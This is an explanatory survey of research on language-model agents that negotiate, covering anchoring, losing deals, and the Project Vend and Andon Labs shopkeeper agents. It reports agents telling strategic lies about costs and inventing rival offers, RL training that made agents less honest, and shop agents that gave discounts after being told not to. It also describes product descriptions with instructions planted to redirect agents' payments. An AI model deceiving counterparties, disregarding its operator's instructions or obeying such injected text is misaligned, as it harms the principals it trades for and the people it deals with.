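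Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, came closer to separating anchoring from inference. They ran 322 haggles per condition over 161 goods from Craigslist, the classified-advertisement site. In one condition they told the seller to open above its target price, and in another they also warned the buyer about the tactic. A warned buyer has less reason to treat the opening as evidence of cost. Converted into shares of the gap between the two sides' target prices, the results show buyers paying this much more than when nobody mentioned the tactic:

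| Buyer | Seller | Extra paid, no warning | Extra paid, warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 27% | 22% |
| o1 | GPT-4o | 28% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5 | 29% | 14% |
| QwQ | Qwen2.5 | 18% | 0% |

QwQ is a version of Qwen2.5 trained to reason at length before answering. Both faced the same seller model, so at least some of the warned Qwen2.5's extra 14% must come from the buyer. This is the best evidence here of something like anchoring, and it shows that a reasoning model can avoid it. It isn't conclusive, because Takenami and colleagues told the buyers that the opening offer was high but not by how much, and a buyer that splits the difference would overpay in the same way.

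In 32 of the 50 cases that Takenami and colleagues examined, GPT-4o buyers were also more satisfied after paying more. The researchers suggest that the buyers saw the drop from a high opening price as a success. This explanation doesn't fit their example of a flat, in which the seller came down by $400 in the ordinary negotiation but only $300 after opening high.

### Haggling over a supply contract

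Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. A manufacturer makes a product for $30 a unit and sells it to a retailer, who resells it for $60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment, taking turns for up to ten rounds. Only the retailer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40.

Liang and Xu computed an equilibrium for comparison, in which each side does the best it can given what it can infer from the other's offers. If the buyer opens, its offer reveals whether demand is high or low, and they settle in round one. If the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts at once, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in round two. The equilibrium averages 1.25 rounds, compared with 2.98 for the models.

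Whether the extra rounds were a mistake depends on how much value a deal loses through delay. In the main experiment, each further round multiplied a side's profit by its "patience", which was 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4. At 0.9, a deal in round three is worth 81% of the same deal in round one. The models' contracts captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before this discounting, but only 66.2% after it. However, a round between two agents takes seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the discounting as a stress test. The strongest models took the longest, 3.25 rounds, and captured 98.9% of the surplus before discounting, while the weakest took 2.75 rounds and captured 91.0%. Longer haggling was therefore better for a principal who can wait a minute.

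Opening offers in this study revealed roughly how much buyers needed, which can easily be mistaken for anchoring. When buyers opened, the correlation between the quantity they first proposed and the quantity in the final contract was 0.91. But high-demand buyers opened at about 78 units and low-demand buyers at about 42, close to what each group needed, and within the groups the correlation was only 0.35 and 0.31. For payments, it fell less, from 0.86 to 0.69 and 0.63. Some of the remaining correlation could be anchoring, but it could also reflect differences between models, since a model that opens with a tough offer presumably holds out for more later.

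Which side opened made almost no difference to the split. Buyers got 54.1% of the surplus when they went first and 52.8% when they went second. This is much better evidence than AgoraBench's ten haggles per model, although the contract is more complicated to haggle over than a camera.

Models differed in how much they conceded, and the size of their concessions was a poor predictor of how well they did. In matches between flagship models from three companies, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max barely lowered its price as a seller, yet it kept only 27.3% of the surplus. Its opening prices tended to be only slightly above its costs. GPT-5.2 made the largest concessions of the three sellers and kept 43.3%. Gemini 3 Pro did best as both buyer and seller, with opening offers that claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus.

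### Gaining from ignorance

Miceli-Barone and colleagues at Edinburgh studied what an agent gains by knowing the other side's limit. Their buyers and sellers bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap for up to six rounds, each submitting a price and a message at the same time in every round. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. An informed agent knows the other side's exact limit, while an uninformed one knows only the range it came from. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's is between $2.10 and $3.00.

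In all five models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, uninformed agents got most of the surplus when trading with informed ones, although economic theory suggests the informed agent should. Uninformed buyers got 58% to 70% of the surplus, and uninformed sellers got 62% to 68%. When both sides were fully informed, they split it roughly equally.

The offers show how this came about. Take a bag of rice with a seller's limit of $1.65 and a buyer's limit of $2.55, and apply the average offers across the five models:

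| | Seller opens | Buyer opens | Seller's last ask | Buyer's last bid | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both informed | $2.44 | $1.76 | $2.06 | $2.08 | $2.07 |
| Only the buyer informed | $2.96 | $1.83 | $2.22 | $2.27 | $2.24 |

The uninformed seller opens near the top of the range it has been given, which here is well above anything the buyer would pay. It then concedes more than an informed seller would, but it starts so high that it still gets a higher price. The informed buyer opens a little more generously than usual and concedes more, so it pays about 17 cents more than it would to a seller who knew its limit.

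Miceli-Barone and colleagues say that uninformed agents "anchor" on their prior, the range they were told about. That isn't anchoring in the sense used here, because the range is real information. Opening at the favourable end of the range isn't obviously a mistake either, since an agent can bid again without penalty and has five more rounds in which to come down. The informed side makes the mistake. A buyer who knows that the seller would take $1.65 can see that $2.96 is a bluff and has no reason to pay more because of it.

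The informed agents tried to use what they knew. A GPT-5.2 judge scored their honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full helpfulness), and they averaged slightly above 1, the score for misleading but technically true claims. The misleading messages didn't win them a better price. When the researchers removed the messages and let GPT-5.2 agents exchange only numbers, the uninformed side still had the advantage, although the uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half.

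Each model in this experiment played against itself. An informed agent that concedes to a copy of itself might do even worse against a tougher opponent, or an uninformed agent's bluff might fail against one. The team also tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which did not show the effect.

### Better prompts and worse behaviour

Oh and colleagues tried to make buyers bargain harder by giving them a score to maximise. The score, MERIT, is a weighted sum of the buyer's share of the surplus, the fall in price from the seller's opening offer (as a fraction of the gap between that offer and cost), and how closely the item matches what the buyer wanted. The weights, about 1.01, 0.88 and 1.10, come from a survey in which people compared pairs of haggles.

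The score for the $480 camera is 0.20 + 0.41 + 1.10, or about 1.72. If the seller had opened at $520 and the price had still been $480, the score would have been 1.60. A discount from an inflated list price therefore raises a buyer's MERIT score, so the buyers' profits are a safer measure of whether the prompt helped.

The prompt also tells the buyer to estimate the seller's cost. For comparison, the team tested a plain prompt and a fixed schedule that raises the buyer's offer steadily from 50% to 100% of its budget. Against a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller, the average profit per attempt, with the share of attempts that ended in a deal, was:

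| Buyer | Plain prompt | MERIT prompt | Fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | $22.50 (99.6%) | $30.70 (99.1%) | $25.10 (50.4%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $14.40 (100%) | $24.10 (99.8%) | $6.30 (12.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6.10 (99.8%) | $19.60 (99.8%) | $40.60 (67.1%) |

The MERIT prompt raised profits for all three buyers and lost them almost no deals, so the plain agents had been settling for too little. Sonnet 4.5 did even better with the fixed schedule, earning more than six times what it earned using its own judgement, although it lost a third of the deals. The same schedule worked very badly for DeepSeek, whose seller usually walked away.

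The useful part of the prompt seems to be the instruction to think about the seller. When Oh and colleagues told a GPT-4o buyer to consider the seller's likely cost and flexibility, without giving it the formula, its MERIT score against Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 1.12 to 1.64, compared with 1.61 with the formula. They also fine-tuned a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on negotiations that people had preferred. Its score hardly changed when there was only one product (1.325 to 1.332), but when there were several to choose from, its score rose from 0.99 to 1.46 and it closed many more deals.

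Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by trial and error towards a reward. They used two algorithms, GRPO and CISPO, and the reward was the agent's share of the surplus. Under the training conditions, buyers learned to push the price down by about 45% of the surplus, and sellers learned to push it up by 35% with GRPO and 47% with CISPO.

The seller trained with CISPO drove the average price above the buyer's limit. The untrained buyer, which had been getting 63% of the surplus, now lost money on average. The rules allowed buyers to bid more than the goods were worth to them.

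Honesty scores also fell, by about 0.35 points for trained buyers and 0.44 to 0.72 for trained sellers, from a starting level of around 2, even though the training did not reward deception. The direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size. A second judge model ranked the experiments almost identically, but the GPT-5.2 judge agreed with a researcher's hand scores for 20 haggles only 27% of the time.

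Trained buyers and sellers succeeded by different means. When the researchers suppressed the messages, the CISPO buyer's price advantage almost disappeared, so that advantage had depended on its messages. The CISPO seller's prices stayed high, but in haggles where it didn't know the buyer's limit, the share ending in a deal fell from 63% to 2.5%. The seller apparently needed friendly messages to get buyers to accept its prices.

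After a model was trained to play both roles against itself, its prices shifted in the seller's favor rather than splitting the surplus fairly, and it closed fewer deals, which cut the total gain from trade by up to 14% of the available surplus. In one haggle over a 5 kg bag of salt, for example, the buyer in the untrained model opened by offering its exact limit of $6.17 and paid $5.84. After training, the seller asked for $7.00 while writing blandly about a mutually agreeable deal, and the buyer paid $6.50.

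### Holding a position or leaving it

In the Edinburgh experiment, with the same model on both sides and full information, buyers did slightly better than sellers, getting 50% to 56% of the surplus. If selling agents valued goods more because they owned them, as in the endowment effect that Kahneman and colleagues found with mugs, they would hold out for more than buyers do. The apparent lack of this effect is unsurprising for goods held for resale. The researchers set the price limits so that a deal was always worth making, so the deal rate of nearly 100% does not show that the agents were too ready to trade.

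The evidence mostly suggests that agents readily move from a price they have named, even without a reason. Informed agents conceded more to an uninformed opponent than to an informed one, although they could learn nothing new about the opponent's limit from its offers.

Not all models are stubborn hagglers. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared models with people in a sale where any price from $225,000 to $235,000 suited both sides. On its index of rigidity in making concessions, people scored 0.60 to 0.65 when they could exchange only offers. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.04, and the paper suggests that it yields too early. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.71 as a seller but went back and forth as a buyer in the camera haggle, so stubbornness may depend on the role as much as on the model.

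Much of the behaviour might come from a tendency towards an even split. In Liang and Xu's study, when the buyer was the impatient side, its equilibrium share of the surplus was about 13%, but the models gave it 40%. When the seller was impatient, the buyer's equilibrium share was 91%, but the models gave it 71%. An agent with this tendency will look stubborn when the other side opens near an even split, and weak when the other side opens far from one.

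Splitting the difference between the openings doesn't fully explain the price. In the rice example with an uninformed seller, it would give $2.40, while the average offers lead to $2.24, because the informed buyer resisted part of the seller's bluff. But an agent that moves even partway towards the middle can be exploited by anyone who opens with an extreme demand and is willing to lose some sales. The CISPO seller did this to an untrained buyer, and the seller's deal rate fell by 28 percentage points.

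## Accepting deals worse than no deal

An agent that refuses every offer worse than its reservation price can never make a losing deal, however badly it haggles. In experiments with models from 2025 and earlier, the weakest still made losing deals in roughly 10% to 20% of negotiations. The strongest models of 2026 almost never do when their reservation price is a single number they already know, but they can still lose money if someone lies to them about the goods.

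### Budgets that no seller could meet

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had agents haggle over cars, electronics and houses. They collected 100 real products with their retail prices, had GPT-4o estimate what each one cost the seller wholesale, and used a random 50 in the experiment. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Each buyer had one of five budgets, which for a Toyota Camry would be:

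| Budget | Amount | Prices within both limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × retail | $32,394 | $21,596 to $32,394 |
| Retail | $26,995 | $21,596 to $26,995 |
| Midway | $24,296 | $21,596 to $24,296 |
| Wholesale | $21,596 | $21,596 only |
| 0.8 × wholesale | $17,277 | none |

With the lowest budget, the agents should not make a deal, because any price exceeds the buyer's budget or falls below the seller's cost, and $20,000 does both.

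Nine models played both roles against each other and against themselves, for up to 30 rounds. By design, that gives each model 2,250 negotiations as a buyer and 2,250 as a seller. The rates below are shares of all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal:

| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
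| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

Buyers overspent only when their budget was below the retail price. Across the three budget levels where this was the case, Qwen2.5-7B overspent in about 20% of negotiations and o4-mini in 5%. Sellers sold below cost most often to buyers with the lowest budget. Qwen2.5-7B did so in almost 18.5% of those negotiations, and o4-mini did so occasionally, though it never sold below cost at any other budget level.

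Negotiating skill only roughly predicted how often a model overspent. OpenAI's o3 was the best negotiator of the nine models, yet it overspent more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini, which overspent only about eight times. Some of the smaller figures may also reflect measurement error. A GPT-4o judge decided from the buyer's message whether the buyer had accepted, and a second GPT-4o prompt extracted the price from the seller's message. If the judge mistook a polite counteroffer for an acceptance, the result could look like an over-budget purchase.

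Selling below cost is a losing deal by definition. Going over budget is slightly different, because a budget is the amount the principal can spend, which may be less than the car is worth to them. Someone with $24,000 in the bank might be willing to pay $25,000 if they had it. Going over budget is still a serious failure, because the principal can't pay for the car.

With the largest budget, some buyers stayed within their limit but paid more than the retail price. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, this often began when the seller asked for the buyer's budget. The buyer revealed it, despite being told not to unless necessary, and then accepted a price close to it. GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and the two DeepSeek models never overpaid in this way. A buyer who can get a Camry for $26,995 elsewhere has a reservation price of $26,995, whatever the budget, so paying $30,000 is worse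 than no deal even if it passes a budget check.

Buyers with bigger budgets also got discounts up to nine percentage points smaller. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a generous budget makes agents settle early. However, the budget limit itself may explain some of the gap, because a buyer that stays within a tight budget can only close a deal at a discount.

### One price or a whole contract

The supply contracts in Liang and Xu's experiment were harder to judge. The researchers told both agents to reject any offer that would lose them money. The flagship models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, always did. The middle tier accepted losing contracts in 0.6% of negotiations and the oldest tier in 19.2%. With 720 negotiations per tier in the main experiment, those rates would be about 4 and 138 contracts.

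To check one of these contracts, the retailer has to consider expected demand as well as the unit and resale prices. Suppose it expects demand for 40 units, which resell at $60 each, and the manufacturer offers 60 units for $2,700. The retailer can expect to sell at most 40 of them, for $2,400, so it should expect to lose at least $300. If it only compared the unit price of $45 with the resale price, it would wrongly expect a profit of $900. Two of the three models in the oldest tier, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, answer without reasoning first, a difference that Liang and Xu consider important for reliability.

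In *TERMS-Bench*, the agent haggled with a scripted opponent and only had to compare the price with its own limit to avoid a bad deal. In a third of the episodes, the seller's limit was above the buyer's, so no price was acceptable to both sides. Each model played 600 such episodes. Twelve of the 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, made no deals in them, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one. Qwen3.6-Plus also had the highest count of rule violations, a broader measure that includes offers beyond an agent's own limit, at about 37 of 1,800 episodes.

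GPT-4o-mini was in both experiments. It made no bad deals in 600 chances when it only had to compare two numbers, but it was one of the three models that together accepted losing contracts 19.2% of the time. This suggests that the models accepted many of those contracts because of arithmetic errors. The comparison slightly overstates GPT-4o-mini's ability to recognize bad deals, because in *TERMS-Bench* it also failed to close nearly half of the deals that would have benefited both sides, and an agent that refuses so often will rarely accept a bad offer.

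### Accepting first and calculating afterwards

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to find out how much trading agents should know about each other. In its bargaining game, a seller with a private cost and a buyer with a private value exchange two, four or six messages, and the last message can only accept or reject. Depending on the negotiation, each agent knew only its own number, also knew that some price would benefit both sides, or knew both numbers exactly.

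Claude Sonnet 5, playing against itself, tried to accept a price that would lose it money this often:

| What each agent knew | Losing acceptances | Negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own cost or value | 8 | 90 |
| Also that a good price existed | 5 | 90 |
| Both numbers | 0 | 90 |

A safeguard in the software blocked all 13 trades. Erdogan and colleagues give no such counts for the other nine models. A seller who knows the buyer's value has little reason to ask for more than that, so the zero in the last row may mean that Sonnet 5 received hardly any losing offers, rather than that it was more careful with full information. For the same reason, 8 in 90 probably understates how often Sonnet 5 accepts a losing offer when it gets one.

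In one of the 13 cases, the item cost the seller $35 and was worth $41.40 to the buyer. The seller asked for $70, the buyer offered $32, and the seller came down to $55. The buyer accepted in its last message. In its private explanation, it then calculated that it would lose $13.60 and concluded that it should reject the offer.

In 11 of the 13 cases, the model accepted the offer and then wrote an explanation that correctly recommended rejecting it. In the other two, the explanation wrongly described the offer as profitable, so only those two acceptances look like ordinary arithmetic errors.

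One simple explanation is the reply format, which put the decision first, followed by the price, the public message and the reasoning. Language models write their answers in order, so Sonnet 5 had already chosen to accept before it wrote out the subtraction. Erdogan and colleagues also ran every model at a low reasoning setting, which left little room to calculate beforehand, whereas *TERMS-Bench* used the highest setting available. Running the same negotiations with the reasoning first would show how much of the problem comes from the format. It wouldn't explain why the hasty answer was to accept, which could reflect a tendency to agree.

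### Demanding too much

Erdogan and colleagues also ran auctions in which no one could trade at a loss, because the rules barred buyers from bidding above their value and sellers from asking less than their cost. Each auction had three buyers and three sellers, who each submitted one price without seeing the others'. The software paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. If a pair's bid was at least as high as its asking price, the two traded at the midpoint.

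When the agents knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, they did well. When they knew the exact figures, nine of the ten models achieved smaller total gains. As shares of the maximum possible gain, the results included:

| Model | Rankings only | Exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
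| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The pairings were still almost perfect, but buyers bid less than sellers asked. Suppose an item costs the seller $40 and is worth $80 to the buyer. If the buyer bids $70 and the seller asks for $50, they trade at $60. Once each knows how much the other can afford to give up, the buyer might bid $50 and the seller might ask for $70. They then don't trade, so they lose the $40 of joint surplus. With every model, sellers asked for more when they had exact figures, and with all but one, buyers bid less.

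This is a failure to trade, the opposite of accepting a bad deal. Sonnet 5, which made the 13 losing acceptances, was barely affected, while Opus 5.5 lost almost a third of its gains. Agents in these auctions could not converse or try again, which may matter as much as the information. In the bargaining game, full information made some models more likely to agree. With four messages, GPT-5.1's agreement rate rose from 70% to 93.3%, although the split became much less even.

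In negotiations limited to two messages, a GPT-5.1 seller responding to a fully informed buyer's offer kept an average of 0.4% of the surplus when the two agreed, which was still better than no deal. When agents swapped two kinds of goods, full information lowered total gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum for GPT-6 Sol but raised them from 72.1% to 85.6% for Sonnet 5.

### Lies about costs and lies about goods

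An agent that calculates correctly can still lose money by believing a lie, depending on what the lie is about. In one of the mixed-model negotiations, Sonnet 5 was selling an item that cost it $22.40 to a GPT-5.1 buyer who valued it at $26.60. The buyer offered $25. Sonnet 5 replied that this was below its cost, although it had calculated a $2.60 profit in its private explanation for the same turn. The buyer took the claim seriously and raised its offer to $26. Sonnet 5 refused that too, and both got nothing.

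The false claim may have moved the buyer by a dollar, but it couldn't have moved the buyer past $26.60. A lie about the seller's cost changes the price a buyer thinks it can get but leaves the item's value to the buyer unchanged. The same is usually true of an invented rival offer. *LLM Rationalis?* found that OpenAI's o4-mini invented one in 7% of negotiations and people did so in 3%. Such lies can reduce an agent's surplus or lose it a deal, but an agent that knows its own limit can still refuse any offer that would leave it worse off than no deal.

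A lie about the goods is more dangerous because it changes the limit itself. Bansal and colleagues tested this in the Magentic market by letting some businesses put false claims in their descriptions. They tried three tactics: claiming fake credentials such as restaurant awards, inventing reviews and thousands of satisfied customers, and frightening customers with stories of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. They then counted how many of three possible payments went to the dishonest business.

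Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to every tactic. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash typically made fewer than one payment in three to the dishonest business. GPT-4o was much more vulnerable, and the small open models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were especially susceptible to false credentials and invented reviews. Qwen3-14B made too few payments to judge its vulnerability. Some descriptions also contained instructions addressed to the agent, which often led the weaker models to send every payment to the dishonest business and sometimes worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

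These counts show who got the money, not how much the customers lost. A restaurant with a fake award may still serve the right dish at a fair price, and Magentic's scoring formula then gives the customer full marks.

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, did measure the loss. Ten GPT-4o sellers and ten GPT-4o buyers traded for ten rounds at fixed prices. Sellers chose the quality of their goods and could lie about it, and buyers learned the truth only after paying:

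| Sold as | Actual quality | Price | Worth to buyer | Buyer's gain | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | $8 | $12 | $4 | $4 |
| Low | Low | $3 | $4 | $1 | $1 |
| High | Low | $8 | $4 | −$4 | $6 |

Buyers could see each seller's ratings, though new ratings took time to appear. With ratings as the only protection, runs averaged 45.8 counterfeit sales out of 357, or about 13%. At $4 each, these cost buyers $183 per run.

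The buyers bought everything on offer, so a bad rating did not reduce a seller's sales. Lei and colleagues attribute the purchases to the buyers' large budgets, which exceeded the total value of the goods for sale. The budgets made it possible to buy from a seller with bad ratings, but they don't explain why the buyers chose to.

Even so, buyers gained on average from buying goods sold as high-quality. The reported totals imply that they paid for about 262 such items per run, of which 17% were counterfeit, assuming that no seller passed off good items as bad ones. The average gain was therefore about $2.60 per item. Refusing all of these items would have made sense only if a buyer expected more than half of them to be counterfeit. Each counterfeit left its buyer worse off, but most decisions to buy were probably reasonable given what the buyers knew.

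The researchers then let sellers attach a warrant, backed by an $8 deposit for claims of high quality. A buyer who received a counterfeit could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit, which turned the buyer's $4 loss into a $3 gain and left the seller with a $2 loss. Counterfeits fell to 14 out of about 462 sales, and the buyers' total gain rose from $776 to $1,485. The warrant changed the sellers' incentives, so buyers did better without having to become more suspicious. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer models might choose more carefully as buyers.

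### A pull towards agreement

Some agents may accept bad deals because they would rather agree than refuse. This preference is the hardest of the possible causes to isolate. It is also the closest to over-readiness to trade, since an arithmetic slip or a false belief is weak evidence of how attached an agent is to what it has.

The instructions in some experiments push agents towards a deal. Zhu and colleagues told buyers to aim to complete the transaction at the lowest possible price and to reject anything over budget. With the lowest budgets, an agent couldn't do both, and some of the overspending may come from giving the first instruction too much weight. Erdogan and colleagues avoided this problem by telling agents that agreement brought no extra reward, so Sonnet 5's 11 contradictory acceptances are better evidence of a tendency to accept deals, even with the awkward reply format.

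Weak agents also have trouble ending a negotiation. When Zhu and colleagues gave buyers a low budget, Qwen2.5-7B, the worst overspender, was also especially likely to keep haggling until the 30-round limit, even after the seller had named its lowest price. It seems to have had difficulty refusing a deal, rather than a tendency to accept any price, since it kept haggling when it could have accepted. Its negotiations sometimes ended in a bad deal and sometimes in no deal.

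Friendliness seems to lead stronger models to accept worse prices, but not to go past a limit they know. The scripted opponents in *TERMS-Bench* sometimes revealed their mood and intentions in their messages and sometimes hid them. When the messages were revealing, all 13 models got a smaller share of the surplus, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, and the paper reports that warm messages led them to concede too much. The same models made only one bad deal in 7,800 episodes where no good deal was possible.

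### What a hard limit can stop

In Zhu's experiment, the limits were stated only in the prompt, and the software let every deal through. A few lines of code that compared the price with the limit before a deal became binding would have stopped every purchase over budget and every sale below cost, as the safeguard did for Sonnet 5. The same check would have prevented Claudius, the AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's Project Vend, from selling below cost, provided someone had entered the right costs.

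For a supply contract, the code has to calculate expected profit from a demand forecast, as Liang and Xu recommend for weaker models. This is still easy to automate, and it prevents the arithmetic error if the forecast is sound.

The safeguard saved the buyer $13.60 by stopping the $55 purchase, but the two agents still missed the $6.40 they could have shared at a price between $35 and $41.40. If the software had instead returned an error and allowed another message, the buyer could have made a counteroffer.

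The price cap should be the lower of the buyer's budget and the price available elsewhere, because a Camry buyer with a $32,394 budget could overpay by more than $5,000 without exceeding it. A cap doesn't protect against counterfeits that sell for the same $8 as the real item. A buyer facing those needs a way to check the goods or get its money back, such as the warrant.

Keeping the limit in code also means the agent can't reveal it, because the agent never receives it. The buyers that told sellers their budgets could have worked from a lower target while the software held the true ceiling. However, such an agent will sometimes reject a price its principal would have accepted, unless the software passes offers between the target and the ceiling to the principal for a decision.

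## Project Vend and the shopkeeper talked into discounts

Most of the agents described so far haggled over one deal at a time, and the experimenters told them what the goods were worth. A shopkeeper has to find out its own costs, and it often deals with the same customers again. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had an agent run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent lost money by selling too cheaply and passed up some easy profits.

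### A fridge and a Slack channel

The shop was a small refrigerator with stackable baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shopkeeper was an instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius. The two companies told it to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

Claudius could search the web, email wholesalers, change the prices on the iPad and keep notes. It needed the notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. Claudius's emails went only to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling it. The customers were Anthropic employees, who wrote to Claudius on Slack.

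The customers weren't typical, since they tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions for making harmful substances, but it was much worse at resisting requests for a lower price.

### How one discount became many

Employees would ask Claudius on Slack for a better price, and it would respond sympathetically with a discount code. Other employees then cited these discounts to bring their own prices down, even after Claudius had given them a quote. Claudius also gave some customers items for free, ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

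Most of the damage probably came from reuse of the discount codes. Suppose a snack costs the shop $2 and sells for $3, and a code takes 25% off, bringing the price to $2.25. Of ten customers, eight would pay $3 and two would pay no more than $2.25. Without the code, the shop sells eight snacks and makes a profit of $8. If only the two reluctant customers get the code, it sells all ten and makes $8.50. If everyone gets the code, it still sells ten but makes only $2.50. Every sale is still profitable, but the shop makes $6 less than it would have if only the two reluctant customers had used the code.

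A shop can gain by giving a discount to one person who wouldn't otherwise buy, provided other customers don't find out or can't use it. But Claudius did business in a group chat, where other customers could see its offers.

Claudius also had a standing 25% discount for Anthropic employees. One of them questioned whether this was wise when "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to simplify its pricing and eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

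A discount that nearly everyone gets can make sense if the shop raises its list price to compensate. A shop that wants $3 for a snack, for example, can list it at $4 and take off 25%. Claudius lowered its prices whenever someone asked but almost never raised them. Anthropic reports that it raised a price because of high demand only once, when it put Sumo Citrus up from $2.50 to $2.95.

It is unclear why the discounts returned. Claudius may have given in to new requests, which would be over-readiness to trade. It may have drifted back to its old policy, which would be status quo inertia. Or it may have lost track of its announcement, since Anthropic names learning and memory as substantial problems in this phase. Anthropic didn't publish a log of the first new code. Knowing whether a customer had asked for that code and whether the plan was still in Claudius's notes would largely settle the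 question.

### Metal cubes

The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of tungsten cubes to sell for less than it had paid. An employee had asked for a cube as a joke, others did the same, and Claudius was soon dealing in what it called "specialty metal items". It quoted prices without doing any research, and some were below what the cubes cost.

Each of those sales was a losing deal. Buying a cube and then selling it for less also fits the definition of a money pump, even without circular preferences, because the shop ends up with no cube again and less money than it started with. Claudius had quoted a price before it knew its reservation price, so it couldn't tell a good order from a bad one.

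Employees who could buy a metal cube below cost had little reason to stop at one. The cubes don't spoil, and appetite doesn't limit how many a person wants, as it does with snacks.

### The $100 six-pack

Claudius missed a very profitable sale by not agreeing to a customer's request. The customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the US, so the shop could have made up to $85 before shipping and labour. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions.

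Claudius also kept selling Coke Zero for $3.00 after a customer pointed out that the employee fridge beside the shop had the same drink for free.

These look like the opposite of the discounts, and in one sense they are. But "status quo" refers to something different in nearly every case:

| What happened | Status quo at stake | What Claudius did |
|---|---|---|
| Customers asked for discounts | Price list | Departed from it |
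| Customers cited other people's discounts | Prices it had already quoted | Lowered them |
| A customer offered $100 for Irn-Bru | Range of goods | Kept to it |
| A customer pointed out the free Coke Zero | Price list and range of goods | Kept to both |
| Demand for a product was high | Price list | Kept to it, with one exception |
| A customer criticised the 25% discount | Discount policy | Dropped it, then returned to it |

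None of these cases shows attachment to the stock itself, which Claudius sold too cheaply or gave away. It is harder to say whether Claudius was attached to its price list, because it abandoned the list when a customer asked for a discount but kept to it when the facts justified a change.

Claudius may have given whatever reply was easiest at the time. Offering a discount code or promising to keep something in mind takes one message, while getting Irn-Bru would have taken research, an order and a delivery. But Claudius did make the effort to buy the cubes, which is evidence against this explanation.

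### Fifty dollars of credit for one dollar

By August 2025, Andon Labs had agents running seven vending machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. The company wrote in its *Safety Report* (2025) that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit and that they regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit. Some gave discounts after Andon Labs had explicitly told them not to.

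The worst case began with a "Happy Hour" in which an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold everything for $1, including special orders. It agreed to sell one customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. Another customer couldn't find anything he wanted, so the agent offered him $50 of store credit for $1. A third, called Ben in the report, asked for a thousand of those credits. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been harmless. After Ben corrected it, the agent agreed to sell him $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying.

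Ben had paid nothing and had about $49,000 to spend. The last step is also the closest these records come to a textbook money pump, because the agent accepted store credit as payment for store credit at fifty to one. Ben made this trade once, and the agent called it a "brilliant business move". A customer who kept repeating it could have turned $1 of credit into $50, then $2,500, then $125,000.

After someone asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable, the agent calculated that it had committed to goods costing about $493,345 against $40 of revenue. It asked Andon Labs for guidance in a message that still listed Ben's $1,000 as a major injection of cash. It eventually cancelled orders, and nobody collected the goods.

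A customer had earlier asked the agent to put a "trust" score and a "business" score in every message. Andon Labs thought the agent was focused far more on those scores than on profit, so ordinary generosity does not explain all of this. The agent announced a 10 out of 10 for trust as it agreed to the $50,000.

### A manager for the shopkeeper

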